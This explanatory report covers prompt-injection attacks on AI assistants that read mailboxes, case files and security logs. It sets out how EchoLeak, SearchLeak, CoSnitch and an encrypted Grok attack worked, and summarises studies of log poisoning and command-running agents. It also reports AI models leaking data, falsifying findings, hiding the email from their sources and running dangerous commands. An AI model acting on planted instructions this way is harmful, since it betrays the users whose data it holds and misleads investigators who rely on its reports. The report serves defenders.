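# How hackers can take over AI assistants that have access to investigations

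## How an outsider can take over an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a language model that is connected to an institution's data and answers questions about it. Police forces, security teams, law firms and companies now let such assistants read seized devices, security logs, case files and mailboxes, often because there is more material than the people on the case could get through. This gives the assistant investigative access, which is permission to read, and sometimes to act on, the confidential records that an inquiry depends on. An outsider who gains control of the assistant gains some of that permission, and seldom has to break into the computers that run the model. In one well-documented kind of attack, the outsider writes text and leaves it where the assistant will read it.

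### A fraud inquiry with 5,000 emails

Suppose a manufacturer suspects its purchasing manager of taking kickbacks from the owner of a small trucking firm. An investigator in the legal department copies 5,000 emails from the mailboxes of the manager and a few colleagues, gives an AI assistant access to them, and asks it who approved the trucking firm's invoices and whether anyone objected.

The model answers from its context, which is all the text it is given when it answers. The context starts with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. For example, the legal department might have written there that the assistant must cite an email for every statement and keep the inquiry confidential. Next come the investigator's question and the emails. These are either a handful that a search program picked as relevant or, for a full review, all 5,000 in batches. Only emails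 in the context can affect the answer, but any word in them can do so, including words at the bottom that no human would scroll down to.

The assistant described so far can only produce text. Developers let it act by giving it tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, look up a payment or send a message. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An assistant that can use tools this way is called an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) has a stricter definition, which also requires features such as state that lasts over several turns and plans of several steps, but the tools matter most for the fraud inquiry.

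Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting a model to tools and data sources. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic claims more than 400 million monthly downloads of the developer kits and describes MCP as the industry standard, though these are a vendor's claims about its own invention. The mail server and the accounting system still require proof that the agent has permission to use them, so the agent holds access tokens, digital keys that let software use an account without a password. These tokens commonly work for anyone who presents them.

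### Why a model can take data for instructions

The system prompt is text, the investigator's question is text, and so is the email in which the haulier wishes the purchasing manager a happy Easter. As the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes it, everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens" before it reaches the model. (Tokens in this sense are fragments of words and have nothing to do with access tokens.)

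Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the attacker in those early cases was the user, who told a chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will read, so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built themselves, and described what an attacker could do, such as steal data or make the assistant give wrong summaries of other people's emails. They also found that instructions on a web page could steer the model in a browser's sidebar even when the person viewing the page could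 not see them.

Engineers have fixed a similar weakness in databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine cannot run the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models may never have such a fix. A database engine processes data and instructions differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with fewer privileges can get it to use its own privileges on their behalf.

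Developers wrap each stretch of the context in role tags, machine-readable labels that separate the system prompt, the user's request, the model's own output and the material that tools return. They also train models to give tool material no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why this defence fails in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag a passage had carried. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only how the tags affected that activity. The researchers then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifier still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, that the words were the user's, and at most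 20 per cent that they were tool output.

This is role confusion, in which the model judges where text comes from largely by how it sounds, even when the label conflicts with that. Role confusion also partly predicts which attacks work. In a researchers' demonstration with 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) was 2 per cent where the planted command registered least as the user's own and 70 per cent where it registered most. If Ye and colleagues are right, David C slightly overstates the matter, because the tags do have an effect inside the model, though a weaker one than the wording, but the difference would hardly matter to the haulier. It is not yet known whether the largest models behave in the same way, because the classifier work covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters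 (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

### Four ways in

The haulier needs only an email address. He can write to the purchasing manager about delivery dates and add a few lines at the end for an AI reader. If the company ever collects the mailbox, its own investigator will put those lines into the AI assistant's context. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if it doesn't require the victim to make a mistake or do anything the attacker prompts. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked through an email of this sort.

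Many assistants search for the few passages closest to the question, and planted text has no effect unless it is among them. Much of the earlier research sidestepped this obstacle. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11 standard document collections and found that natural questions never brought up ordinary planted text. But an attacker can get past the obstacle by tuning the text to the search. In the paper's demonstration, a single email led agents built on GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in about 80 per cent of runs. The obstacle may not exist in an investigation. If the investigator wants all 5,000 emails reviewed, the assistant skips the search and reads even the crudest planted text along with everything else.

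An attacker who steals the agent's credentials doesn't need to trick the model. With a copy of the agent's access token, the attacker can read the mailboxes using ordinary software, even when the assistant isn't running. How much the attacker can access depends on the token's permissions, which is why software should have only the permissions its task requires, a practice called least privilege.

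An attacker can also alter the text an assistant is given before it opens any evidence. The system prompt is stored text, and anyone who can edit it can instruct the assistant with the operator's authority. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes from earlier sessions that the software adds to later contexts. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could copy itself into such a memory. Brodt and colleagues list this persistence as one of seven stages in prompt injection attacks, which they say have come to resemble ordinary malware. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory during a routine search and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing abnormal to detect in either session. In the manufacturer's case, a planted email might leave a note that internal audit has already cleared the haulier, and the assistant would still have that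 note when a colleague opened a different inquiry in the autumn. Chu also describes malicious MCP servers that hide instructions in their tool descriptions, which the agent reads without opening any evidence.

The last route is to tamper with the model itself. Someone who can reach the model before the company installs it can corrupt its training data or its weights (the numbers set during training) to build in a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers now study such backdoors systematically, and Chu cites a benchmark that covers eight strategies for planting them. A haulier who wants to save his contract is unlikely to do this, but a state or a criminal group that fears many inquiries might.

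### Disclosure, false findings and unauthorised actions

A hijacked assistant can harm an inquiry by disclosing confidential material, putting something false into the findings, or taking an action that nobody authorised. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, gives a small example of each from researchers' tests of Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model hardened for the same purpose. While reviewing a support request, the model emailed a customer's identity and the subjects of his case history to the attacker. In a legal task, it cited an aviation statute that does not exist. In a third test, where a refund was due on one damaged item, it refunded ten orders that belonged to other customers. In the fraud inquiry, a hijacked assistant could send the haulier the list of witnesses, wrongly clear him in its report, or release his frozen payments.

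Practitioners have given the most thought to disclosure. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the set of three conditions for exfiltration, which means moving confidential data out to an attacker: the assistant has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. A tool that loads an image from a web address is enough to send data out, and so is a link for the user to click, because the address itself can contain the stolen text. If any one of the three conditions is missing, the theft fails. The manufacturer's assistant cannot do its job without the first two, so a careful company would remove the third by blocking outgoing messages and web requests.

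A few months later, Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed an extension from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to any ability to change state or communicate externally, so it also covers unauthorised actions. The rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties in one session. It does not cover misinformation in the agent's answer, which Meta counts among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection.

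That ranking may suit an agent that books travel, but the purpose of an investigation is to produce findings, and an attacker can cause a false finding with untrusted content alone. The haulier's email can make the assistant report that the finance director approved every invoice, without sending data anywhere. The company's block on outgoing messages does nothing to prevent this, because even an assistant with no tools, no network connection and no secrets to steal could make the same false report.

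There is some evidence that false findings are also easier to obtain than leaked information. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn synthetic industrial documents into safety summaries, inspection reports and similar records, and inserted malicious instructions into the input in 3,000 trials. On the most robust model, a version of Claude Sonnet that the paper names inconsistently, instructions to falsify a fact succeeded in 45 per cent of trials and instructions to leak information in 2 per cent. On GPT-4o, the figures were 100 per cent and 40 per cent. The researchers suggest that an instruction to falsify looks like a correction, which users request every day, rather than an order to break a rule.

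I would not carry these percentages over to a mailbox.

The tests used supplier forms and maintenance notes, and half the instructions were attached to the prompt rather than placed inside a document. Leaking meant exposing details in the output, but no outsider received them. However, falsification succeeded most often with both methods of delivery.

### What is unusual about investigative access

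The fraud assistant reads text by people who may lose their jobs or their freedom if it gets the answer right, whereas an assistant that answers questions about a company's holiday policy mostly reads text by colleagues who want it to be correct. The company cannot filter out what these people write. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes this point about agents that survey scientific literature. For them "the corpus is the input", so hostile documents arrive through the channel that the work depends on. Meta gives the example of an email agent that accepts messages only from trustworthy senders, but in a fraud inquiry that restriction would discard evidence.

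The assistant can also read far more than an ordinary employee can. It has access to several people's mailboxes, which may contain legal advice, personnel complaints and the whistleblower's name. David C endorses a principle from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If this were applied strictly, an assistant with the haulier's email in its context could see only what the haulier may see. But the investigator wants it to compare that email with the payment records and the finance director's private correspondence, because the comparison would reveal the fraud.

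Secrecy makes both disclosure and error worse. A leak can warn suspects while they still have time to destroy records. Few people know of the inquiry, so few can notice a wrong answer. For example, if a summary wrongly says that nobody objected to the invoices, the accountant who did object never sees it. Greshake and colleagues warned that manipulation becomes more dangerous when users cannot easily verify the output, as with large documents. Hardly anyone who gives an assistant 5,000 emails plans to reread them all. Even an investigator who opens the original message may not see what the model received, and this perception gap matters most with seized devices.

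## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Researchers have carried out an attack like the fictional haulier's on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send an employee's confidential material to an outside server. The lab named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities) and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

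Ravia (2025), who heads the lab that discovered the vulnerability, describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse the attack chain defence by defence, but they worked from published material and did not run the attack. The first-hand evidence therefore comes from one team's demonstration, though Microsoft accepted the report and fixed its product.

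### What Copilot could reach

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, Teams chats and the company's internal SharePoint sites, and puts whatever looks relevant into the context. It has the same permissions as the employee. Only people inside the organisation can ask it questions, but outsiders could still get text into its context by emailing an employee.

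EchoLeak exposed whatever was in Copilot's context at the time: the conversation so far, the emails and files Copilot had just fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than everything the employee could open, but Copilot had picked those emails and files as relevant to the employee's question. If the investigator in the fraud inquiry had just asked who objected to the trucking firm's invoices, the context would contain the objection and the name of the accountant who made it.

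### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot's search first had to find the email, but the attacker cannot know what the employee will ask. Such searches commonly turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare them. An email about one subject would come up only for questions near that subject, so Ravia's team wrote a very long email, expecting the search software to split it into passages. Each passage had a heading from everyday office life, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions.

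The team also considered a subtler method, using random misspellings. These barely hinder a language model, but they can greatly change the numbers that the search program uses to represent a passage. With one of OpenAI's models for producing such numbers, a misspelt text could be less similar to its original than a phrase about greeting cards is to one about the philosophy of science. Aim Labs did not know which search model Microsoft used, so it used the headings instead. Ravia reports that these brought the email up for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate. It was wrong to assume that a search for relevant material returns material that belongs to the subject, because the search measures resemblance, which an email's sender can control.

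Sources differ on what triggers this "zero-click" attack. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot reading the email while scanning the mailbox in the background. In the accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral, Copilot retrieves the email after an employee asks it an ordinary question. The employee does have to use the assistant, but would have done so anyway, and never needs to open the attacker's message.

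Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and stop them before they enter the context. Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as though they were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. The classifier's designers had assumed that an order to a machine looks different from a request to a person. Ravia partly blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might help less than he hopes, because business mail consists largely of people asking each other to find and forward things, and the same sentence is harmless or hostile depending on who acts on it.

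The email was now in Copilot's context alongside the company's internal documents, and it contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive item there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent, and he considers it the core of the attack. Copilot's permission system was built on the assumption that checking who was asking was enough. The employee was allowed to see every document in the context, but the model also followed instructions from the email's sender, who was allowed to see none of them.

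The attackers still needed a way to receive the stolen text. Copilot could not send email by itself, but it could write a web address. The attackers' instructions made it write an address on their server with the stolen text attached. Once a browser opened that address, the attackers could read the text in the server's logs.

Microsoft had foreseen this too, and had Copilot strip links to outside sites from its answers. But Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation that allows several ways of writing a link. The filter caught the usual form, in which the address directly follows the linked words, but missed the reference form, in which the address appears separately at the end of the text. Microsoft had assumed that the filter would recognize the same links as the program that displays the answer. Aim Labs could now make Copilot leak data with one click from the employee.

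Using an image instead of a link meant the employee didn't have to click anything. Markdown uses almost the same syntax for images and links, and the filter had the same gap for both. A browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, so it would send the request, with the secret in the image's address, while the employee was still reading the answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

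The last barrier was the content security policy of Copilot's page, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The list named mostly Microsoft's own domains, so the browser blocked the request to the attackers' server. The policy was written on the assumption that trusted domains would not forward requests elsewhere, so the researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attackers' site. They also found one in Teams that required no invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded it to the attackers with the secret still in the address.

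Copilot usually lists the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the email. The attackers added a line asking the recipient, for compliance reasons, never to refer to the message, and Copilot left the email out of its sources. An investigator checking a strange answer would probably start with those sources, but the attacker could keep the email off the list.

Some of these failures are ordinary web security flaws, and a company can verify that it has fixed them, for example by making a filter recognise the forms of a link it missed or by closing a relay. It cannot be as certain that it has fixed the injection itself or the mixing of trusted with untrusted text. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular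 attack. Microsoft writes that it does not count on stopping every injection and tries to ensure that a successful one does no damage.

Links and images are only the simplest ways to get data out. Microsoft points out that an assistant with tools can write data directly to a public place, such as an open code repository. Even a tool that carries no text can leak a single yes or no if the attacker can observe whether the assistant used it. That would be enough for a haulier who wants to know whether the company has opened an inquiry into him.

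### The repair, and whether anyone used the flaw

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found more related problems in May. He said the whole process took five months, which he considered long, and that one reason was that the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn what kind of vulnerability it was. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install.

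Reddy and Gujral report that the changes to Copilot included removing reference-style links and embedded images from outside content and adding options to restrict its use of external messages. They relied on public accounts, not on Microsoft's engineers. The security vendor SOC Prime, in its summary *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, also lists optional controls that keep external or specially labelled emails away from Copilot, and warns that they make it less useful. These controls have the same drawback for the fraud inquiry as a rule that admits only trusted senders.

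Microsoft also writes in its article on defences that after each reported leak it looks for variants and blocks the general class, as with an earlier image leak found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. EchoLeak, which the article does not mention, suggests that this promise is hard to keep. A rule that deletes links works reliably only on the kinds of link its designers anticipated, and Aim Labs got past Microsoft's rule by using another kind.

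No customer is known to have been attacked. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with the problem before it affected customers, and exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists exploitation as "No". Ravia knows of no victims either. The public depends on Microsoft's claim about its own product. Microsoft may well have had logs to search, because the last step of the attack ran through its Teams service, but the spokesperson's statement does not explain how the company knows that no customers were affected.

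Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" means that the product was in daily use, not that a criminal attacked anyone. "First" needs qualifying, because Willison commented at the time that EchoLeak was an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. His comment doesn't contradict Ravia's narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious item or could take only limited data, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

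### The same leak in other products

Early in 2026, the email program Superhuman turned out to have a very similar flaw. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison reports that when a user asked the program's assistant to summarise recent mail, an instruction in one untrusted message made it submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's form. The attacker did not need Aim Labs' headings, because a request to summarise recent mail brings in every recent message, including the attacker's.

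Getting the data out was also simpler than in EchoLeak, which needed a trusted service that would forward the secret. Superhuman allowed images from Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data that arrives in a web address. The attacker could therefore open a Google account and collect the secret in a form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

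A year after EchoLeak, researchers at Varonis, a data security company, demonstrated another attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. They called it SearchLeak, and Microsoft made it public in June 2026. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could expose emails, calendar details and indexed files. The link contained the attacker's instructions, so the attacker didn't need to plant an email for Copilot to retrieve.

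In the final step, which would have been familiar to Aim Labs, the attack used Bing's image search to relay data to the attacker's server, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited.

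Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw on 18 August 2026, and some reports have confused the two. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the August flaw in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version, Copilot Personal. Varonis' own report, *CoSnitch* (2026), places it in Copilot Personal, and the United Nations University (UNU) also excludes the business product. However, people do connect Copilot Personal to accounts that hold work material.

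CoSnitch began with a click on a link to Copilot's real website. The link contained a complete request, and an undocumented setting made Copilot carry it out as soon as the page loaded. EchoLeak had to disguise its instructions as office correspondence, and it worked only if the model followed instructions from an email. CoSnitch needed no disguise because the software presented the attacker's words as the user's request. The researchers discovered the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a request could not run by itself, and Copilot's explanation included the setting that made it possible.

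The data also left by a different route. Copilot can read web pages on request, and the attacker's instructions had it search a connected Gmail account, put what it found into a web address and open that address. Copilot made the request itself, so the attack did not need the browser to load an image. In one test, Varonis obtained the body of an email containing a password. A separate weakness let a web page write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches eight months later, on the day the flaws were disclosed. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited them.

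Two days later, the security company Adversa AI published an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. In *Grok chat history leak* (2026), the victim asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains instructions encrypted with a strong modern cipher, along with the key and directions for decrypting them. The encrypted instructions appear to a filter only as scrambled characters, because filters inspect text without running programs to decrypt it. Grok can run programs, so it decrypts the passage in its own workspace, follows the instructions and sends the user's chat history to the attacker.

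This attack keeps its instructions encrypted until the filter has finished, whereas EchoLeak got its instructions past the filter by making them sound normal. Adversa AI's interpretation is that the model also treats the decrypted text as more trustworthy because it appears as the output of code the model has just run. If Ye and colleagues are right about role confusion, the instructions might have worked unencrypted, had they got past the filter.

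Adversa AI sells security for AI agents and has withheld the text of the working attack, so its result is harder for outsiders to check than Aim Labs' was. It told xAI about the problem in June 2026 and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), relaying a report by the technology site Ars Technica, also said Grok was still leaking at that time. This is the only flaw described here without a reported fix. A related trick made Google's Gemini produce material it normally refuses to produce, though Adversa AI says the trick's success rate had fallen sharply since June.

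### How often people plant instructions

Researchers produced all these leaks, which show what an attacker could do but not how many people try. The largest attempt to measure that is a study of public web pages that Google researchers published in April 2026. They searched Common Crawl, a free archive that copies two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They looked for known patterns of injected instructions, then had Gemini and human reviewers sort the results.

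The first finds had to be sorted because most were false alarms. Research papers, tutorials and security articles quote injections to explain them, and a pattern search cannot distinguish quoted injections from real ones. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining finds included pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away from a site, tricks to improve a page's search ranking, helpful guidance for AI readers and some malicious attacks.

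Few of the instructions tried to extract data. One asked the AI to email out the computer's password file and the folder where its owner keeps login keys. Google found no significant amount of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

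Google's count is the best evidence that attacks like EchoLeak were still rare in the spring of 2026, but it is only indirect evidence about company mailboxes. Common Crawl contains no private email, and Google left out social media, where people had already seen injections. A search for known patterns would also tend to miss an email like the one Aim Labs wrote to resemble normal business, and would be very unlikely to find an encrypted instruction. The count is better read as a minimum for public websites.

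Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported in March on what its own monitoring picked up, including the first case it had seen of text planted to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. This case is closer to an investigator's concerns than most data theft is, because the person who planted the text wanted a favourable judgement, as the haulier would. Unit 42's report also includes a notice, apparently for AI readers, not to follow the commands it reproduces, so it is a good example of the harmless material that Google had to weed out.

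Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint later found ten planted instructions aimed at financial fraud, destroying data and stealing software keys. A Forcepoint researcher said that the harm grows with the AI's privileges, and that an assistant that can only summarise carries little risk. That is true of theft and sabotage, but such an assistant can still be tricked into reporting false findings.

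The security company Zscaler later documented two campaigns, a payment scam that posed as software documentation and an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes how the attackers pushed their pages up the search results so that an agent would find them, then hid instructions in parts of the page that people cannot see. Raising the pages' search ranking served the same purpose as Aim Labs' headings, which was to get the AI to retrieve the attacker's text.

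Real attackers made these attempts, but this evidence doesn't show that any succeeded. Someone who scans web pages can find an instruction, but can't tell which agents read it or what they did next. To learn that, an investigator would need the agents' own records, which might show a payment that no user requested or a web request with part of someone's mailbox in the address.

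## Log entries that mislead a security team's assistant

AI assistants now also read logs, in which web servers, firewalls and login systems record each request or attempted login. They do this mostly in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch organisations' networks for break-ins. Other software collects the log entries in one place and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. Analysts then decide whether the alert reflects a real attack, write up what happened and choose a response, and an assistant can draft all of this.

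After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used its own language-model agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* (2026). It used its own agents because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked the attack material it needed to analyse.

Attackers choose much of the text in these logs. With each request, a browser sends the web address it is requesting and its own name and version, and the server records both as sent. Anyone can replace the browser's name with several sentences of English. Login systems also record the username entered in a failed attempt. The fictional haulier had to hope that the company would collect the mailbox he wrote to, but an intruder can rely on the server to log his request. He can also include an instruction about how to describe the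 attack in the same request that carries it out.

### An intruder who changes his own address

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes tests by a consultant at SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue. He asked language models to summarise logs for security analysts, and hid an instruction in the logs to report a false source address (the number that identifies the computer a request came from) and not mention the change. He put the instruction first in the browser name, then in the requested web address, then in the username of a failed login to a server. In each published example, the summary gave the false address.

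For the last test, the consultant tried to incriminate an innocent computer. Online documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for a Windows username, which would have left little room for an instruction, but he found that Windows logged 120 characters of an attempted username and another 120 of the domain name next to it. The model's summary wrongly placed the failed login at a payroll workstation and included a recommendation to investigate that machine's address. A real analyst might have done so while the attack continued elsewhere. Microsoft told him that the long fields did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

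The summaries also left out the planted text. For example, the model shortened the browser name to its ordinary part, and it reported that the failed Windows login had no domain name, although that field contained half the instruction. An analyst who opened the original log line would have seen both the instruction and the true address. The researcher used unnamed models and printed one answer per example, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

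### Which planted text works

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measures how often log entries mislead a security team's assistant. It assumes an attacker who can send traffic to a public server but has no password. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs but doesn't know the model's instructions.

The researchers generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, 120 of them attacks and 80 harmless. They added planted text to one randomly chosen field of every malicious entry and gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a model made by OpenAI. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text was of four types:

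- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from a security administrator who has approved the entry
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log entry and then adds what looks like the system's own verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data.

They also compared four defences. The weakest pasted the log into the request without any safeguard. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a program that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags and restricted the model's answer to a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences. Four types of text, four defences and three tasks make 48 conditions.

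The table gives the attack success rate on the malicious entries. The first figure in each cell is for the weakest defence and the second is for restricted answers, the defence with the lowest average success rate.

| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0%, 0% | 7%, 0% | 9%, 1% |
| False authority | 68%, 33% | 49%, 24% | 34%, 20% |
| Forged structure | 17%, 16% | 96%, 38% | 39%, 10% |
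| Order made to look encoded | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Direct orders never got a malicious entry labelled benign, whatever the defence. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models against this well-known wording. Their simulated analyst, built from the results of earlier research, had predicted that direct orders would succeed 92 per cent of the time under the weakest defence. A security team that relied on the older research would have tested its assistant against an attack that hardly worked any more.

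False authority worked much better on labels. Pandey and Bhujang report that the model noticed the signs of an attack but gave them less weight once someone who sounded senior had approved the entry. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where text comes from largely by how it sounds. Tags still cut the success rate from 68 to 15 per cent.

Summaries fared worst because they give the model more ways to go wrong. To corrupt a label, the planted text has to push the model to one particular wrong word, but in a summary the model also chooses what to mention and how serious to sound, and either choice can obscure the attack. In one test, the log entry contained an obvious SQL injection followed by a forged ending, and the model described the entry as routine application traffic.

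The paper reports that forged structure almost never produced an explicit verdict of "benign" in a summary, even where it corrupted 96 per cent of summaries. A program that checked summaries for that word would therefore have missed nearly all the corrupted ones, although the one corrupted summary that the paper prints contains the word.

Some of the gap between summaries and labels comes from the scoring. The researchers counted a summary as corrupted if it omitted the attack or played it down, but counted a label as corrupted only if it was "benign". However, the orders made to look encoded corrupted no summaries. The model evidently reported these attacks when the planted text did not affect it, so the scoring cannot explain most of the 96 per cent.

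Across all tasks and types of text, the average success rate fell from 26.6 per cent under the weakest defence to 17.3 per cent with tags, 13.2 per cent with phrase removal and 11.8 per cent with restricted answers. These averages make every defence look better than it is, because half the attacks included hardly ever worked and a competent attacker would not use them. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about a half to just under a quarter. An attacker can also send as many requests as he likes.

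Restricted answers were not always the best defence. Against false authority on labels, they did worse than tags alone (33 per cent compared with 15). The researchers suggest that when a model has fewer permitted answers, the false claim shifts more of its decisions towards benign. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

All these figures come from gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024, so they don't reliably predict how a current model would behave. The logs were also artificial, and real logging software often shortens long fields, which could cut off part of an instruction. Text that looked official worked better than text that gave orders. This pattern may hold for longer than the exact percentages, and it also appears in tests of larger and newer models.

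### When the assistant can run commands

The assistant in those tests could only write text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read the logs of programs running in the cloud, look for the cause of a fault and run commands to repair it. The attacker again needs no special access, because a program that fails on something a user typed commonly copies the user's words into an error message in the log.

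Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs and error reports, and prepared ten harmless examples for comparison. He gave each one to eight models five times, so each model faced 160 attempted attacks. His software intercepted every command before it could do damage. The table shows the results when the system prompt permitted the agent to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless logs |
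|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command as written, but in 31 of the 160 attempts it ran some other dangerous command that it had devised itself. It ran no such commands in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text probably prompted them.

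Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on hostile ones, which suggests that it was too ready to act in general. Some of the harmless logs described repairs that had already been made, and an agent that repeats an old repair can do damage without any attacker. Still, Opus ran the attacker's exact command about 14 times.

Claude Sonnet flagged 72 per cent of the attacks and Claude Opus flagged 80 per cent. But a model can detect an attack and still carry out part of it. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that a command would send data to a suspicious address, removed the address and ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on what the logs presented as a live system.

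Here too, the way a planted command was disguised affected whether the assistant ran it. GPT-4o refused a command presented as an override in all five attempts, but ran another in all five when the text cited an invented company procedure. Devstral justified running a command by writing, "The resolution is documented in the logs". An engineer might give the same reason for trusting a colleague's notes, but could call the colleague to check them.

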